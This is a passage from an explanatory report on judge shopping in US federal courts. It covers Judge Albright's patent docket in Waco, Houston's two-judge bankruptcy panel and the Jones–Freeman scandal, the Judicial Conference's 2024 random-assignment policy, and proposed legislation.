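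Albright, a former patent litigator, joined the Western District of Texas the following year. Until then, Waco had received fewer than ten patent suits a year. In a letter quoted in *Forum Crowding* (Narechania, Kisch and Scoville, 2024), two senators later wrote that he had "openly solicited cases at lawyers' meetings". He also adopted procedural rules for patent cases that favoured plaintiffs. He was the only district judge in Waco and received every case filed there, so a patent owner who sued there could be certain that Albright's rules would apply.

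Procedure matters a great deal in these suits because most of them settle, and the size of the settlement depends on how much the defendant will pay to avoid a trial. Suppose a defendant would spend $3 million defending a suit through trial and has a 30% chance of losing and paying another $10 million. Its expected loss is $6 million, so it saves money by settling for anything less. If the court's procedures add $2 million to the cost of the defence, the expected loss rises to $8 million, even though the patent is no stronger.

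Albright's handling of transfers put more pressure on defendants. The Federal Circuit, which hears nearly all patent appeals, repeatedly chastised him for hoarding patent cases, as Kass (2026) recounts in *Judge Albright Changed The Landscape Of Patent Litigation*. A defendant who cannot get a transfer must litigate in the court its opponent chose. One of the two senators, Thom Tillis, also complained to the Patent Office about "unrealistic trial scheduling". An early trial date gives a defendant less time to prepare and makes it spend much of its money sooner.

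### The 2022 order and where the suits went

In response to the senators, Chief Justice John Roberts promised to look into assignment rules that let a plaintiff choose a judge. On July 25, 2022, the Western District's chief judge, Orlando Garcia, ordered that Waco's new patent cases be randomly assigned among roughly a dozen judges across the district. If twelve judges received equal shares, a patent owner would have about an 8% chance of drawing any one of them.

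The table shows where patent owners filed before and after the order. The figures for 2021 to March 2024 come from Gugliuzza and Anderson's *Where Are the Patent Judge Shoppers Going?*, and those for 2025 come from ip fray's *Judge Alan D. Albright, known for transforming Texas’ Western District* (2026). The approximate counts are calculated from percentages.

| Period | Court or judge | New patent suits, with share of the US total |
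|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Eastern District of Texas | More than 2,500 (nearly 50%) |
| 2015 and 2016 | Gilstrap, Eastern District | More than 1,000 a year (over 25%) |
| 2019 and 2020 | Gilstrap | Barely 6% |
| 2021 | Western District of Texas | About 990 (25%) |
| 2021 | Albright, Western District | 931 of 4,005 (23%) |
| 2023 | Western District | About 520 (17%) |
| 2023 | Albright | 207 of 3,123 (7%) |
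| January to March 2024 | Western District | 13% |
| January to March 2024 | Albright | Just under 10% |
| January to March 2024 | David Counts, Western District | 19 (about 2.5%) |
| January to March 2024 | Gilstrap | Nearly 20% |
| 2025 | Gilstrap | 19% |
| 2025 | Counts | 5% |

Albright's caseload of new patent suits fell by 78% between 2021 and 2023, while the national total fell by only 22%. The order evidently had a large effect, but a smaller one than random assignment would suggest. Even if all of the district's 520 or so patent suits in 2023 had been randomly assigned among twelve judges, an equal share would have been about 43, but Albright received 207. Gugliuzza and Anderson explain that many suits filed in Waco still went straight to him because they were related to his earlier cases.

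The order also left plaintiffs able to choose their judge elsewhere in the district. In the Midland-Odessa division, Judge David Counts continued to receive every civil case, including patent cases. He had received fewer than ten patent suits in his first five years as a judge, then received 23 between November 2023 and March 2024. One lawyer, William Ramey, filed most of them, so at the time they were weak evidence that patent plaintiffs in general were moving there. But Counts had adopted many of Albright's procedures, and by 2025 he was the second-busiest patent judge in the country, after Gilstrap in Marshall. Together the two received about 24% of new patent suits that year, slightly more than Albright alone had received in 2021.

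Albright moved to Austin in 2024. In April 2026 he announced he would step down, telling Bloomberg Law that he missed being a trial lawyer. He left at the end of August, and the law firm A&O Shearman announced on September 1 that he had joined its patent litigators in Austin. The court is reassigning his pending cases to other judges, including Counts.

Lawyers disagree about whether patent owners will keep coming to the Western District. Bloomberg Law's *Patent Cases Clog Texas Federal Court as Certainty Search Shifts* (2026) describes them as fleeing to another Texas court, with little sign of a return even before Albright's announcement. ip fray is more optimistic, because the district is still the third-largest venue for patent suits, after the Eastern District and Delaware. Albright's departure does not change the rule in Midland-Odessa that made it certain a case filed there would go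 to Counts. Extending Garcia's order to the whole district would end that certainty, but patent owners could still file in Marshall.

### A draw between two judges

Large bankruptcies give the party that files first even more control. Under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code, a company can keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. The company chooses the court, and its creditors must pursue their claims there. Companies have qualified to file in Houston by forming a new entity there or "relocating" to a local mailbox, according to Octus' *Federal Judicial Conference Bankruptcy Committee Issues Guidelines Targeting Houston Complex Panel*.

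Jones began building the panel in 2016, soon after becoming chief bankruptcy judge of the Southern District of Texas. Curriden (2025) writes in *SDTX Bankruptcy Court Scandal Timeline* that Jones wanted to persuade larger businesses to file in Texas, and that he also promised easier access to court officials and more predictable procedures. The district's share of large bankruptcies rose from 5.2% in 2011–2015 to 33.7% in 2016–2022, according to figures that Marvin Isgur, the panel's other original member, took from law professor Lynn LoPucki's database.

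In *Letter to Judge William L. Osteen, Jr* (2025), Isgur presents the two-judge panel as a cure for judge shopping. He explains that six of the district's seven divisions have a single bankruptcy judge, and that companies had been filing very large cases in them to pick their judge. Under a 2018 rule, the court pooled complex cases from all the divisions and randomly assigned each one to a panel judge. This reduced a company's chance of getting a particular judge from 100% to 50%.

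That is a real improvement, but a draw between two judges gives little protection against a party that likes both, as in Fort Worth. Suppose a court has five judges, two of whom tend to rule for the companies that file. A draw among all five gives a company a 40% chance of getting one of those two, but if the two make up the panel, the chance is 100%. Judges who want large cases are also the most likely to volunteer for a panel or create one.

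A small panel also makes connections with judges more valuable to law firms that appear often. A firm with 40 large bankruptcies can expect 20 to go to each judge on a two-judge panel, compared with four if ten judges shared the work. The firm can therefore benefit from a friendship with one of the two judges without knowing which cases that judge will get. If that judge properly steps aside from the firm's cases, the other judge gets all of them, as in a single-judge court.

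Random assignment between only two judges also does little to discourage them from competing for cases. If one judge's reforms bring in 100 extra bankruptcies, he can expect to hear 50 of them. In a court of ten judges, he would expect to hear only ten, and his colleagues would have to take the other 90.

### The undisclosed relationship

Elizabeth Freeman was Jones's law clerk before she joined the bankruptcy practice of the Dallas law firm Jackson Walker in 2018. That year Kirkland & Ellis, the country's leading corporate bankruptcy firm, chose Jackson Walker as its main local partner for more than 40 large bankruptcies in Texas. Jones and Freeman were in a relationship and living together, but he kept hearing Jackson Walker's cases and approving its fees. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Bankruptcy Judge Case Manager Says He Knew of Lawyer Romance* (2024) reports that Jones's case manager had known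 of the relationship since at least 2013, and that at least two other court employees knew of it before it became public.

Jackson Walker received a tip about the relationship in March 2021. Freeman told the firm that it was over, and the firm informed Jones of the allegation but did not tell the parties. In February 2022 a partner learned that the relationship was continuing. Freeman left to start her own firm that December. The relationship became public in October 2023, when Michael Van Deelen, a shareholder who had lost his whole investment in a bankruptcy before Jones, sued them both. Jones admitted the relationship the next day, said it had not affected his decisions, and resigned within two weeks.

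Even a fair draw between Jones and Isgur would have sent about half of the firm's complex cases to Jones. But Octus reports that evidence from the later litigation suggests Jones manipulated the assignments so that certain companies got him instead of Isgur.

In the summer of 2020 Jones had 770 large business bankruptcies and Isgur 303, according to The Texas Lawbook. A split this uneven would be practically impossible if the 1,073 cases had been assigned by separate fair draws, but one draw can add dozens of cases to a judge's total. Isgur's count includes subsidiaries, which normally go to the same judge as their parent company, and Jones's probably does too. Testing whether the lottery was fair would require the number of corporate groups and the record of each draw.

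### The fight over Jackson Walker's fees

The US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, has spent three years trying to recover Jackson Walker's fees. In November 2023 it sought about $13 million from 26 cases, and it later expanded the claim to 33 cases. Jackson Walker says Freeman misled it and that there is no evidence the relationship affected any decision. Judge Isgur wrote in 2024 that the firm had "defiled the very temple of justice", and Chief District Judge Alia Moses said in 2025 that there was "no doubt" it had colluded with Jones, according to Thomas in *UST, Jackson Walker Reach $15M Deal to Resolve Agency's Fee Claw Back*.

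Some of Jackson Walker's former clients have settled with the firm separately. In July 2026 Chief Bankruptcy Judge Eduardo Rodriguez recommended approval of nine settlements worth about $4.78 million (Casady, 2026, *Judge Greenlights Jackson Walker Bankruptcy Fee Settlements*). That was 44% of the $10.79 million the firm had earned in those cases. On August 2 the firm and the US Trustee agreed on a further $15 million settlement of the Trustee's own claims. Jackson Walker did not admit fault, but it acknowledged that it had never disclosed the relationship and agreed to an outside review of how it screens for conflicts. On August 4 Rodriguez scheduled a trial despite the agreement.

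By October 5 the $15 million deal was on hold while Rodriguez considered whether the US Trustee had standing to seek the money, according to Berg (2026) in *Jackson Walker Deal Stalled By Standing Issue, Trustee Says*. The bankruptcy court concluded later that month that the Trustee had standing, Geoghegan (2026) reported in *Watchdog Can Pursue Jackson Walker Fees, Judge Says*. That conclusion removed the stated reason for the delay, but the case has since grown. The firm has been resisting sanctions for not telling the court about additional affected cases, which it says the US Trustee had already investigated. On November 25 a bankruptcy judge recommended that the district court examine ten more of the firm's cases, Archer (2026) reported in *Judge Eyes 10 More Cases In Jackson Walker Fee Fight*.

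### Houston keeps the panel

The panel still had two judges after Jones resigned. Isgur, who had left it in 2022, returned to serve with Christopher Lopez, and in July 2024 Alfredo Perez took Isgur's place. Filings dropped steeply after Jones left, then recovered. Kirkland filed no new Chapter 11 case in the district for almost a year, then resumed filing there in September 2024 with a different local firm. In the first half of 2025 Houston received about 40% of all Chapter 11 filings involving more than $1 billion in debt, so Jones was evidently not the only reason companies filed there.

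Other courts have gone further. Since November 2021 the bankruptcy court for the Southern District of New York, which includes Manhattan, has assigned cases with more than $100 million in assets or liabilities at random among all ten of its judges. Until then a company could choose Judge Robert Drain by filing in White Plains, where he was the only bankruptcy judge. The Eastern District of Virginia has also adopted random assignment for its largest cases. The district court that oversees Houston's bankruptcy judges refused a request to abolish the panel, according to the LSTA, a trade association for the corporate loan market. The Creditor Rights Coalition and its partners then asked for a national rule requiring random assignment across each district.

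The Judicial Conference's 2024 policy left bankruptcy cases for further study. On August 21, 2025, the Conference's bankruptcy committee advised courts not to set up panels for Chapter 11 cases, but left them free to decide. Isgur replied four days later that the advice was aimed mainly at his court. He wrote that a random-number generator chose between Lopez and Perez, so neither had more than a 50% chance of getting a case. He also wrote that all the district's bankruptcy judges supported the system.

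Isgur's main objection to random assignment across the whole district is distance. The district covers 44,000 square miles, and a business owner in Laredo or Brownsville whose case went to a Houston judge would have to travel 350 miles to a hearing. He listed 87 open Chapter 11 cases in the six divisions outside Houston. This is a good reason to keep small cases local, but it doesn't explain why only two judges should hear the large ones. New York's rule applies only above $100 million, and a company that got a Houston mailbox so it could file there has already accepted the travel. Isgur also says that four of the five judges have their home offices in Houston. Random assignment among those four would cut the chance of getting a particular judge from 50% to 25% without sending anyone to McAllen, where the fifth is based. The committee might still object to a group of four.

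Isgur also suggests that Congress spread large bankruptcies across the country. Members of both parties have repeatedly introduced bills to make companies file where they have their principal place of business, but all have died in committee.

### Why judges compete for cases

Federal district judges have life tenure and a fixed salary, so extra work brings them no extra pay. Gugliuzza and Anderson suggest seven reasons why some seek it anyway:

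- They find the subject interesting or have practised in it.
- They prefer that kind of litigation to the rest of their docket.
- They enjoy the prestige and popularity.
- They have views about what the law should be.
- The cases bring business to local lawyers and the town.
- The cases bring more resources and staff to the court.
- A reputation in the field can lead to lucrative work after they leave the bench.

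Several of these motives fit Albright and Jones. Albright had practised patent law and returned to it afterwards. Jones wanted to bring bankruptcy work to Texas, and in 2020 The Texas Lawbook credited him with saving the state's bankruptcy practice. These facts don't prove what motivated either judge, since a judge who simply enjoyed patent cases would have behaved much as Albright did. Bankruptcy judges may feel the financial motives more strongly than district judges, because they serve renewable 14-year terms and may need another job.

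Judges who want cases have to offer something to the party that chooses the court. In patent law, that is mostly procedure that gives the patent owner more leverage in settlement talks. Judges' decisions on the merits also matter. In suits filed in 2008 and 2009, patent owners won 45% of the time in the Eastern District of Texas, compared with 26% nationally, although they may have brought different kinds of cases there. Gugliuzza and Anderson think a judge's views matter more in political cases, where plaintiffs look for a judge willing to block a policy nationwide or overlook weak standing. In both kinds of case, the plaintiff needs to know before filing that the case will go to the right judge.

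Parties care about procedure, so a court cannot judge the risk of judge shopping only by its judges' politics. Two judges appointed by the same president can differ greatly in how fast they set trials and how readily they transfer cases. Random assignment keeps a plaintiff from exploiting those differences only if the pool includes judges who have not adopted the procedures that attracted the plaintiff.

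### What crowding does to other litigants

Criminal defendants in Waco could not take their cases to another court when the patent suits arrived, and civil rights plaintiffs had little choice either. Narechania and colleagues studied whether courts handle such cases worse when forum shopping brings in a large number of other suits. They measured how quickly judges finished non-patent cases, how often the losers appealed, and how often the appeals courts reversed. Speed alone would not show whether the cases were handled worse, because a judge who decides faster may be more careless or more efficient.

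Comparing reversals is difficult if the appeals judges are busier too. An earlier study by Bert Huang found that overloaded appeals courts defer more to trial judges, which would hide mistakes made by busy trial judges. Patent suits in Waco largely avoid this problem because their appeals go to the Federal Circuit, while the Fifth Circuit hears appeals from most of Albright's other cases. A surge in patent suits therefore adds to Albright's workload but not to the Fifth Circuit's.

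The study found that some judges in crowded courts handled their cases more quickly, and that in some of these courts criminal and civil rights cases "may get short shrift". This is evidence of harm to people who had no part in the forum shopping, but only in some crowded courts.

Crowding can also cause delay. In September 2025 the Western District had 129 civil cases that had been pending for at least three years, and 70% of them were Albright's, according to Bloomberg Law's *Albright Leaves Hundreds of Cases for Busy Colleagues to Finish* (2026). He also had 446 motions that had been ready for a decision for at least six months, nearly twice as many as any other district judge in the Fifth Circuit. Those figures don't separate patent cases from the rest, so they don't show which litigants waited longest. His colleagues now have to finish his cases, which may make their own litigants wait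 longer.

### Specialists and the size of the pool

Patent suits can depend on how a microchip works, and a judge who has handled hundreds of them needs less explanation than one who sees two a year. Lawyers have praised Albright's efficient, common-sense approach and his clear procedures, which focused on getting cases to trial. In a bankruptcy, a company running out of cash may not survive the time a judge new to the subject needs to learn it. Parties who know how a judge works can also plan and settle earlier, which saves both sides money.

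These benefits are considerable, but most don't depend on letting one party pick the judge. Houston could publish its procedures for complex cases and have all five judges follow them. Companies and creditors would then know the timetable and rules before a case was filed, which helps everyone. They wouldn't know which judge would hear it, and knowing that in advance mainly helps the party that decides where to file.

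A judge's patent expertise also helps defendants less if the judge has to attract cases from patent owners. Suppose generalist judges get 20% of patent cases wrong, with half of the errors favouring each side. A specialist gets only 10% wrong, but always in favour of the patent owner, because owners choose the court. The specialist makes half as many errors, yet defendants still wrongly lose in 10% of cases. Owners get all of the benefit, and they also have more reason to bring weak suits.

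A larger pool of specialist judges would keep much of the expertise while reducing judges' incentive to please whoever files. Gugliuzza and Anderson raise the possibility of a specialised federal trial court for patents alongside the district courts, with defendants entitled to move cases between the two. The court would need enough judges to make each assignment unpredictable, and a small group hearing only patent cases might still develop close ties with the lawyers who appear there. Computer science conferences face a similar trade-off between expertise and unpredictability, and some cap the probability that any one expert will review a given paper.

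If five judges shared Houston's large bankruptcies instead of two, each would gain experience more slowly. But the district had almost 34% of the country's large cases between 2016 and 2022, so each of the five would have received nearly 7% of the national total, more than the whole district's share before the panel existed.

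## The Judicial Conference's 2024 policy on random assignment

In March 2024 the Judicial Conference of the United States recommended that district courts assign a judge at random from the whole district whenever a suit seeks to block or enforce a law across a state or the country. If the Northern District of Texas had adopted this policy, a plaintiff filing such a suit in Amarillo could no longer have counted on getting Judge Kacsmaryk. But the Conference cannot make a district court follow its advice on assigning cases, and within three weeks the Northern District's judges decided not to adopt the policy. Members of both parties in Congress have proposed laws against judge shopping, though only some of their bills would affect suits filed in Amarillo.

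### What the Conference can order

The Judicial Conference makes policy for the federal courts and meets twice a year, with the Chief Justice presiding. Its 26 members are the chief judges of the 13 appeals courts, one district judge from each of the 12 regional circuits, and the chief judge of the Court of International Trade, according to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), the judiciary's announcement of the policy.

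The Judicial Conference has little power over case assignment, because section 137 leaves each district court to divide its own work. ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'* reports that Russell Wheeler, an expert on the courts at the Brookings Institution, thought the Conference was relying on a different statute, section 331. That section lets it "submit suggestions and recommendations to the various courts".

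Circuit judicial councils might be able to do more. A statute that Van Tatenhove quoted in his memorandum to district judges requires each council to make "all necessary and appropriate orders" for running the courts in its circuit. The council for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi could conceivably order random assignment across each district. But section 137 gives a council an express role only when a district's judges cannot agree on their rules, and the Northern District's judges do agree.

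The Supreme Court can also set rules of procedure that bind every federal court. In autumn 2023 the Brennan Center, a liberal legal policy institute, and the law scholar Amanda Shanor asked the Conference's rules committee to consider one that would require random assignment for any suit whose outcome could affect people outside the district. The committee referred the idea to an advisory group, which thought it should stay high on the agenda. By February 2025 the political backlash seemed to have halted the work, according to the Brennan Center's *Judge Shopping, Explained* (2025).

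### From patent cases to federal policy

The 2024 policy grew out of the complaints about Judge Albright's patent docket in Waco. In November 2021 Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, wrote to Chief Justice Roberts about patent suits becoming concentrated in single-judge divisions. Roberts discussed the letter in his annual report that year and asked the director of the Administrative Office to put the issue before the Conference. The Conference had long supported random assignment among judges who hear every kind of case, he wrote, but this can conflict with Congress's purpose in creating districts and divisions, which was that litigants "are served by federal judges tied to their communities".

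The Conference's Committee on Court Administration and Case Management presented its study of patent cases in September 2023, and Congress received it on October 3. The committee concluded that the assignment rules section 137 already lets each court write were the most effective tools. It also found that similar problems could arise in bankruptcy and other civil cases. By then, several plaintiffs had filed in single-judge divisions to seek nationwide orders against federal policies.

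The American Bar Association's *Report to the House of Delegates* (2023) explains how Congress had made this easier. Until 1988, a plaintiff suing in a district with divisions generally had to file in the division where a defendant lived. Congress repealed that requirement without replacing it. Some districts now have a similar rule of their own, while others let a plaintiff file in any division. The report cites 2018 research that found at least 35 divisions in seven states, including 11 divisions in Texas, in which one judge received more than half of the cases.

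In August 2023, the American Bar Association adopted a resolution urging courts to assign judges at random from across the district in suits that seek to block or enforce a state or federal law. Under its proposal, a case would leave the single local judge only if a party objected within a reasonable time. The association wanted to leave cases where they were when everyone was content with the local judge, which makes sense if the parties are real opponents. But in June 2026, Texas and the Justice Department asked Judge O'Connor for the same order, so neither had any reason to object. An outsider could have objected only after joining the case, and O'Connor ruled less than five hours after it began. The Conference's policy does not depend on an objection, so it would have sent that suit to a district-wide draw if the court had adopted it.

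### The memorandum of March 15

The policy that Van Tatenhove sent to the district courts covers two kinds of civil suit:

- those that seek to bar or require the enforcement of a state law throughout the state
- those that seek to bar or require the enforcement of a federal law throughout the country

"Law" includes regulations, policies and executive orders. The policy applies whether the plaintiff wants an injunction or only a declaratory judgment, which states the parties' legal position without ordering anyone to act. Van Tatenhove reasoned that the remedy in such suits reaches beyond the parties and the local community, so the need for a judge with local ties is not compelling. For these cases, the policy resolves the conflict Roberts had described. It also answers much of Judge Ho's defence of the Amarillo courthouse, because ordinary local suits could stay there.

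Whether the policy applies depends on the order the plaintiff requests, not on the importance of the dispute. If Texas asked Kacsmaryk to stop a federal agency from enforcing a rule against Texas alone, the suit would arguably fall outside both categories. So would a private suit with national consequences. The Brennan Center recounts that in autumn 2024 Donald Trump, a Florida resident, sued CBS, a New York company, in Amarillo, arguing that he could sue there because some people in the area had watched the interview he was complaining about. The policy did not apply because he wasn't challenging any law.

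The memorandum's wider guidance does cover suits like Trump's, because it applies to all civil cases, including patent cases. It advises courts to avoid practices that make it likely a particular judge will receive a case, unless there has been a decision that the case belongs in a particular place. A court can draw judges from the whole district for all cases or only for certain categories. It can also have the judge in a single-judge division share cases with judges elsewhere. If Kacsmaryk and Judge Hendrix in Lubbock split each other's new cases equally, a plaintiff filing in Amarillo would have a 50% chance of getting each judge, which would not deter a plaintiff who was happy with both.

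The guidance excludes criminal cases, which Van Tatenhove said raise considerations of their own, and the committee was still studying bankruptcy cases. He also advised courts to put their assignment practices into public rules and orders, and to post any internal plans on their websites. The Northern District of Texas already does much of this by publishing the percentage of cases assigned to each judge. Publication lets outsiders see that Amarillo has only one judge, but it also lets plaintiffs see where to file if they want him. It helps prevent judge shopping only if plaintiffs can't use the published method to predict which judge they will get.

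### Closing the loopholes

A plaintiff could try to evade a district-wide draw by filing a modest complaint in a single-judge division and asking for a nationwide order once it had the judge it wanted. Van Tatenhove suggested that courts adopt rules to prevent this:

- A plaintiff who wants a statewide or nationwide order from the start notes this on the civil cover sheet.
- A party who asks for one later displays the request prominently in the caption, the heading of the motion.
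- If the plaintiff amends the complaint or files a motion to seek such an order within thirty days of the case opening, or before significant steps in the case, the judge sends it back to the clerk for a draw from the district-wide wheel.

These rules would work against a careless or impatient plaintiff, but a patient one could avoid them by asking for an injunction protecting only itself, winning it on day 20 and asking the judge to extend it nationwide on day 31. By then the thirty days would be over and the judge would have taken a significant step. The rules also rely on the judge to give up the case, and a judge who wants to keep it may interpret "significant" broadly.

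Randomly reassigning cases could even help a plaintiff shop for a judge in a division with several judges. Suppose half the judges in the division, and half in the whole district, favour the plaintiff. The plaintiff files a modest complaint and keeps its judge if the judge is favourable. Otherwise it amends the complaint to seek a nationwide order, which triggers a district-wide redraw. This raises its chance of getting a favourable judge from 50% to 75%. A court could prevent this by drawing judges district-wide for all civil cases from the start, one of the options in the guidance, because an amended complaint would then give no reason for a second draw.

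### A firm announcement and an optional policy

The judiciary announced the policy on March 12, in much firmer language than the memorandum used three days later. According to U.S. Courts, the Conference had "strengthened the policy", and judges "would be assigned through a district-wide random selection process". U.S. Courts added that courts could continue to assign other cases to a single-judge division, which implied that they could no longer do so with cases the policy covered. Legal Dive, a trade publication, reported that all federal districts would have to use a random process. In *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment "Policy"*, Anderson and Gugliuzza recall "a few days of confusion". They call the Conference's aim commendable but see at least three major flaws in what it did.

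The announcement also made the policy sound broader than it was. It referred to all civil actions seeking to bar or mandate "state or federal actions", which could include a local business's challenge to a single agency decision. The memorandum covers only suits over statewide enforcement of state law or nationwide enforcement of federal law. Van Tatenhove wrote that the policy and guidance "should not be viewed as impairing a court's authority or discretion". The law professor Josh Blackman, a critic of the policy, pointed to the word "should" as proof that the policy was only guidance.

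On March 14, between the announcement and the memorandum, Tillis, John Cornyn of Texas and Mitch McConnell, then the Senate Republican leader, wrote to chief judges. In their letter to Chief Judge David Godbey of the Northern District, they argued that Congress had left assignment to each court. They cited a failed 1999 bill by Senator Arlen Specter that would have required random assignment, reasoning that nobody would have needed the bill if the law already required it. Whatever the Conference thought, they wrote, the choice was "left to your court's discretion under the law". MSNBC's *A crackdown on "judge shopping" provoked a telling reaction from Mitch McConnell* reports that the letter went to the chief judges of all 94 districts.

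The policy the Conference approved was apparently a recommendation from the start, although the timing could suggest that the senators made the Conference retreat. The text, as Van Tatenhove quoted it from the March 12 session, said that courts "should" apply district-wide assignment, and the announcement had overstated this. The senators were right about the statute, but their argument shows only that a court may let plaintiffs choose their judge. They gave no reason why a court should do so, and said it was not their place to advise Godbey on managing his caseload. In 2021, Tillis had recognized the harm of letting plaintiffs choose their judge when those plaintiffs were patent owners.

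### Refusal in Texas, adoption elsewhere

On March 29, Godbey answered a request from Senator Schumer. He wrote that his colleagues had met that week and that their consensus was "not to make any change to our case assignment process at this time" (as reported by CNN). He left open a later change, but nine months later the court created three more single-judge divisions. Shanor told Thomsen that the refusal showed why a binding rule was still needed.

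Other districts did change their rules after the policy. By February 2025, the Brennan Center had counted some in Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Pennsylvania and Virginia, though it did not name the individual courts. Some districts already had safeguards. Prominent Republican appointees had also supported the policy, including Jeffrey Sutton, chief judge of the Sixth Circuit appeals court, who called it an "elegant solution".

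The 2018 research found 35 divisions where one judge received most cases. Only eight were in states on the Brennan Center's list, Pennsylvania and Virginia. The other 27 were in Texas, West Virginia, Montana, North Carolina and Wisconsin. Some of those districts may have made changes earlier, and the research did not cover every district. Still, courts with little to give up are likely to adopt a voluntary policy, while judges who value their control of a division can decline. Louisiana was not on the list either. According to MSNBC, its Monroe division gave Terry Doughty, a Trump appointee, a nationwide challenge to the Biden administration's efforts against disinformation on social media.

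The federal district court in Massachusetts adopted the policy on February 11, 2025, weeks after a suit over birthright citizenship began there, CBS News reported. Its Springfield and Worcester divisions had one judge each, one appointed by Barack Obama and the other by Joe Biden. The change therefore prevented opponents of the new Trump administration from choosing a Democratic appointee by filing in either division.

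### Who shops for courts and who for judges

Daniel Klerman, a law professor at the University of Southern California, and Alex Klerman of the University of Chicago measured forum shopping and judge shopping in challenges to the Biden and Trump administrations' immigration policies. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Klerman & Klerman on Forum Shopping and Judge Shopping* (2026), they found that liberal and conservative plaintiffs both shop for favourable courts, but only conservatives shop for judges. The Klermans also concluded, from what they call limited evidence, that neither the Conference's policy nor the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) had curbed either practice.

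In an example of conservative judge shopping, Texas filed most of its suits against the Biden administration where it was sure or nearly sure which judge it would get. Judges appointed by Republican presidents received 18 of the 19 challenges to federal policy that the state filed in federal courts in Texas in 2021 and 2022, according to a brief by Vladeck that the American Bar Association cites.

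Liberal lawyers have also tried to choose their judge in at least one case, though not in immigration law. The Texas Tribune's *With an eye on Amarillo courthouse, U.S. senators push to stop federal judge shopping* (2024) reported that a panel of three federal judges in Alabama found that lawyers from several civil rights groups had engaged in judge shopping when they challenged the state's ban on gender-affirming care for minors, and that McConnell cited the episode in the Senate.

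The Brennan Center suggests that liberals do less judge shopping partly because they have fewer chances. Single-judge divisions are more common in rural, conservative areas, and the most conservative districts have resisted drawing judges from other divisions. The Center also sees a moral difference between choosing a favourable court, which it likens to a prosecutor striking some jurors from a random list, and choosing a judge, which it likens to a prosecutor putting people on the jury.

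Liberal plaintiffs may also have less need to pick a judge. By Ho's account, every judge available for certain suits in San Francisco was a Democratic appointee, so a random draw already gave California much of what it wanted. Texas had no such certainty in its two biggest cities. The Klermans' finding may therefore describe correctly what plaintiffs did, but it doesn't show that liberals would be less likely than conservatives to pick a judge if they had a single-judge division like Amarillo with a sympathetic judge. Massachusetts closed its single-judge divisions to such suits too soon to provide a test. A rule against single-judge divisions currently disadvantages conservatives more, which may be why support for the policy divided senators by party when concern about Waco had not.

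The Conference's policy unsurprisingly had little effect on where plaintiffs filed, since the court that conservatives used most refused to adopt it. Klerman and Klerman's result therefore shows that a recommendation failed, but it is weak evidence of how well district-wide draws work where courts use them. Judge Albright's share of patent suits fell sharply after his district imposed one. There was also little time to observe a change, because conservative states had much less reason to challenge federal immigration policy once Trump took office in January 2025, ten months after the Conference issued its policy.

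*Trump v. CASA*, decided on June 27, 2025, took a different approach. Policy Soup's *Court Shopping Deterrence Act* summarises it as limiting the power of federal courts to issue nationwide injunctions. Both liberal and conservative justices had worried about such orders. The Washington Examiner's *Rampant court shopping against Trump gets reprieve with Supreme Court decision* quotes Elena Kagan, a liberal, complaining in 2022 that one district judge could halt a national policy for years. A narrower order makes a victory before a chosen judge less valuable, but plaintiffs still have reason to choose, since filing in Amarillo costs no more than filing in Dallas. If choosing the judge raises a plaintiff's chance of winning from 60% to 90%, the choice is worth making even if the order will cover only one state. Rulings with national effect also continued after the decision. Almost a year later,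 O'Connor annulled the federal rule on shelving deportation cases.

### The bills

Schumer introduced the *End Judge Shopping Act* (2024) that April, after Godbey's refusal, with the support of 39 other Democratic senators. It would require district courts to assign suits randomly among their judges if the suits seek to block or enforce a federal law nationwide or a state law statewide. Its wording is broader than the Conference's because it expressly covers requests to "vacate" or "set aside" a rule, the kind of order O'Connor later made. But the bill has only one operative paragraph, with none of the memorandum's measures against amended complaints. A stubborn court might also claim that a draw from a one-judge division was random. Adding the word "district-wide" would remove that argument.

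McConnell introduced a rival bill, the SHOP Act, on the same day. He told the Senate that the problem was the power of any single judge to issue national injunctions, not one judge in North Texas. His bill would have limited injunctions to the parties or to the judge's own jurisdiction, and let a disciplinary body of judges punish lawyers for judge shopping, The Texas Tribune reported. It would also have changed the rules on where companies may file for bankruptcy and where patent owners may sue, according to the Congressional Record. Under the bill, Kacsmaryk would still have heard every case filed in Amarillo. The Supreme Court has since given McConnell part of what he wanted on injunctions, but the Klermans' early evidence suggests that this didn't stop plaintiffs from choosing judges.

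On July 28, 2026, the Republican senator Eric Schmitt introduced the *BOASBERG Act* (2026), named after the chief judge in Washington. At first sight it is the strictest of the three. Every district court would have to assign all civil cases at random, under a rule that keeps parties, lawyers and judges from influencing who gets a case. A judge could not decline a case after the draw, and a chief judge could not assign cases to himself. If a new case was related to an older one, the judge drawn for it would decide whether to hand it over, and the court would publish the reasons. Courts would also publish their assignment rules and yearly statistics on reassignments, but they would keep secret which judge was on call for emergencies, so that lawyers could not time an urgent filing to get a particular judge.

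However, a clause in the section on district courts preserves the single-judge divisions. The new rules would not prevent courts "from assigning cases filed within a division to 1 or more judges". A plaintiff could still pick Kacsmaryk by filing in Amarillo, despite the bill's general ban on parties selecting a judge. Bublé (2026) reported in *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* that court observers doubted the bill would make much difference.

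In his office's *Senator Schmitt Introduces the BOASBERG Act to Block Judicial Shopping* (2026), Schmitt called Boasberg "the poster child for a rogue judge" and said the bill would stop judges from forcing their way onto cases. The published figures don't show that Boasberg did this, since he received about an even share of the urgent applications in his court. The bill therefore addresses a suspicion about Washington but not a practice openly acknowledged in Texas. Its annual statistics wouldn't settle the suspicion either, because checking a draw requires knowing what was in the deck at the time.

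Another part of the bill might remove some cases from Amarillo, but only after the Supreme Court had acted on them. If the Court reversed a district judge's ruling, or paused an order for more than a brief administrative period, the case would go to another judge in the district, chosen at random. Kacsmaryk would have lost the mifepristone suit in April 2023, when the Court paused his order. But reassignment would always favour the side that had just won at the Supreme Court, by removing a judge who had ruled against it. A judge could also lose a case over one provisional order, before the justices had decided whether he was wrong.

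Neither party can easily pass its version. Republicans lost the House and the Senate in the November 3, 2026, elections, according to the Associated Press' *White House faces unusual obstacle on confirming Trump judges*, and Schmitt's bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January. Democrats could reintroduce Schumer's bill, but Trump could veto it, and his own Justice Department has been filing suits in Wichita Falls.

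### A national lottery

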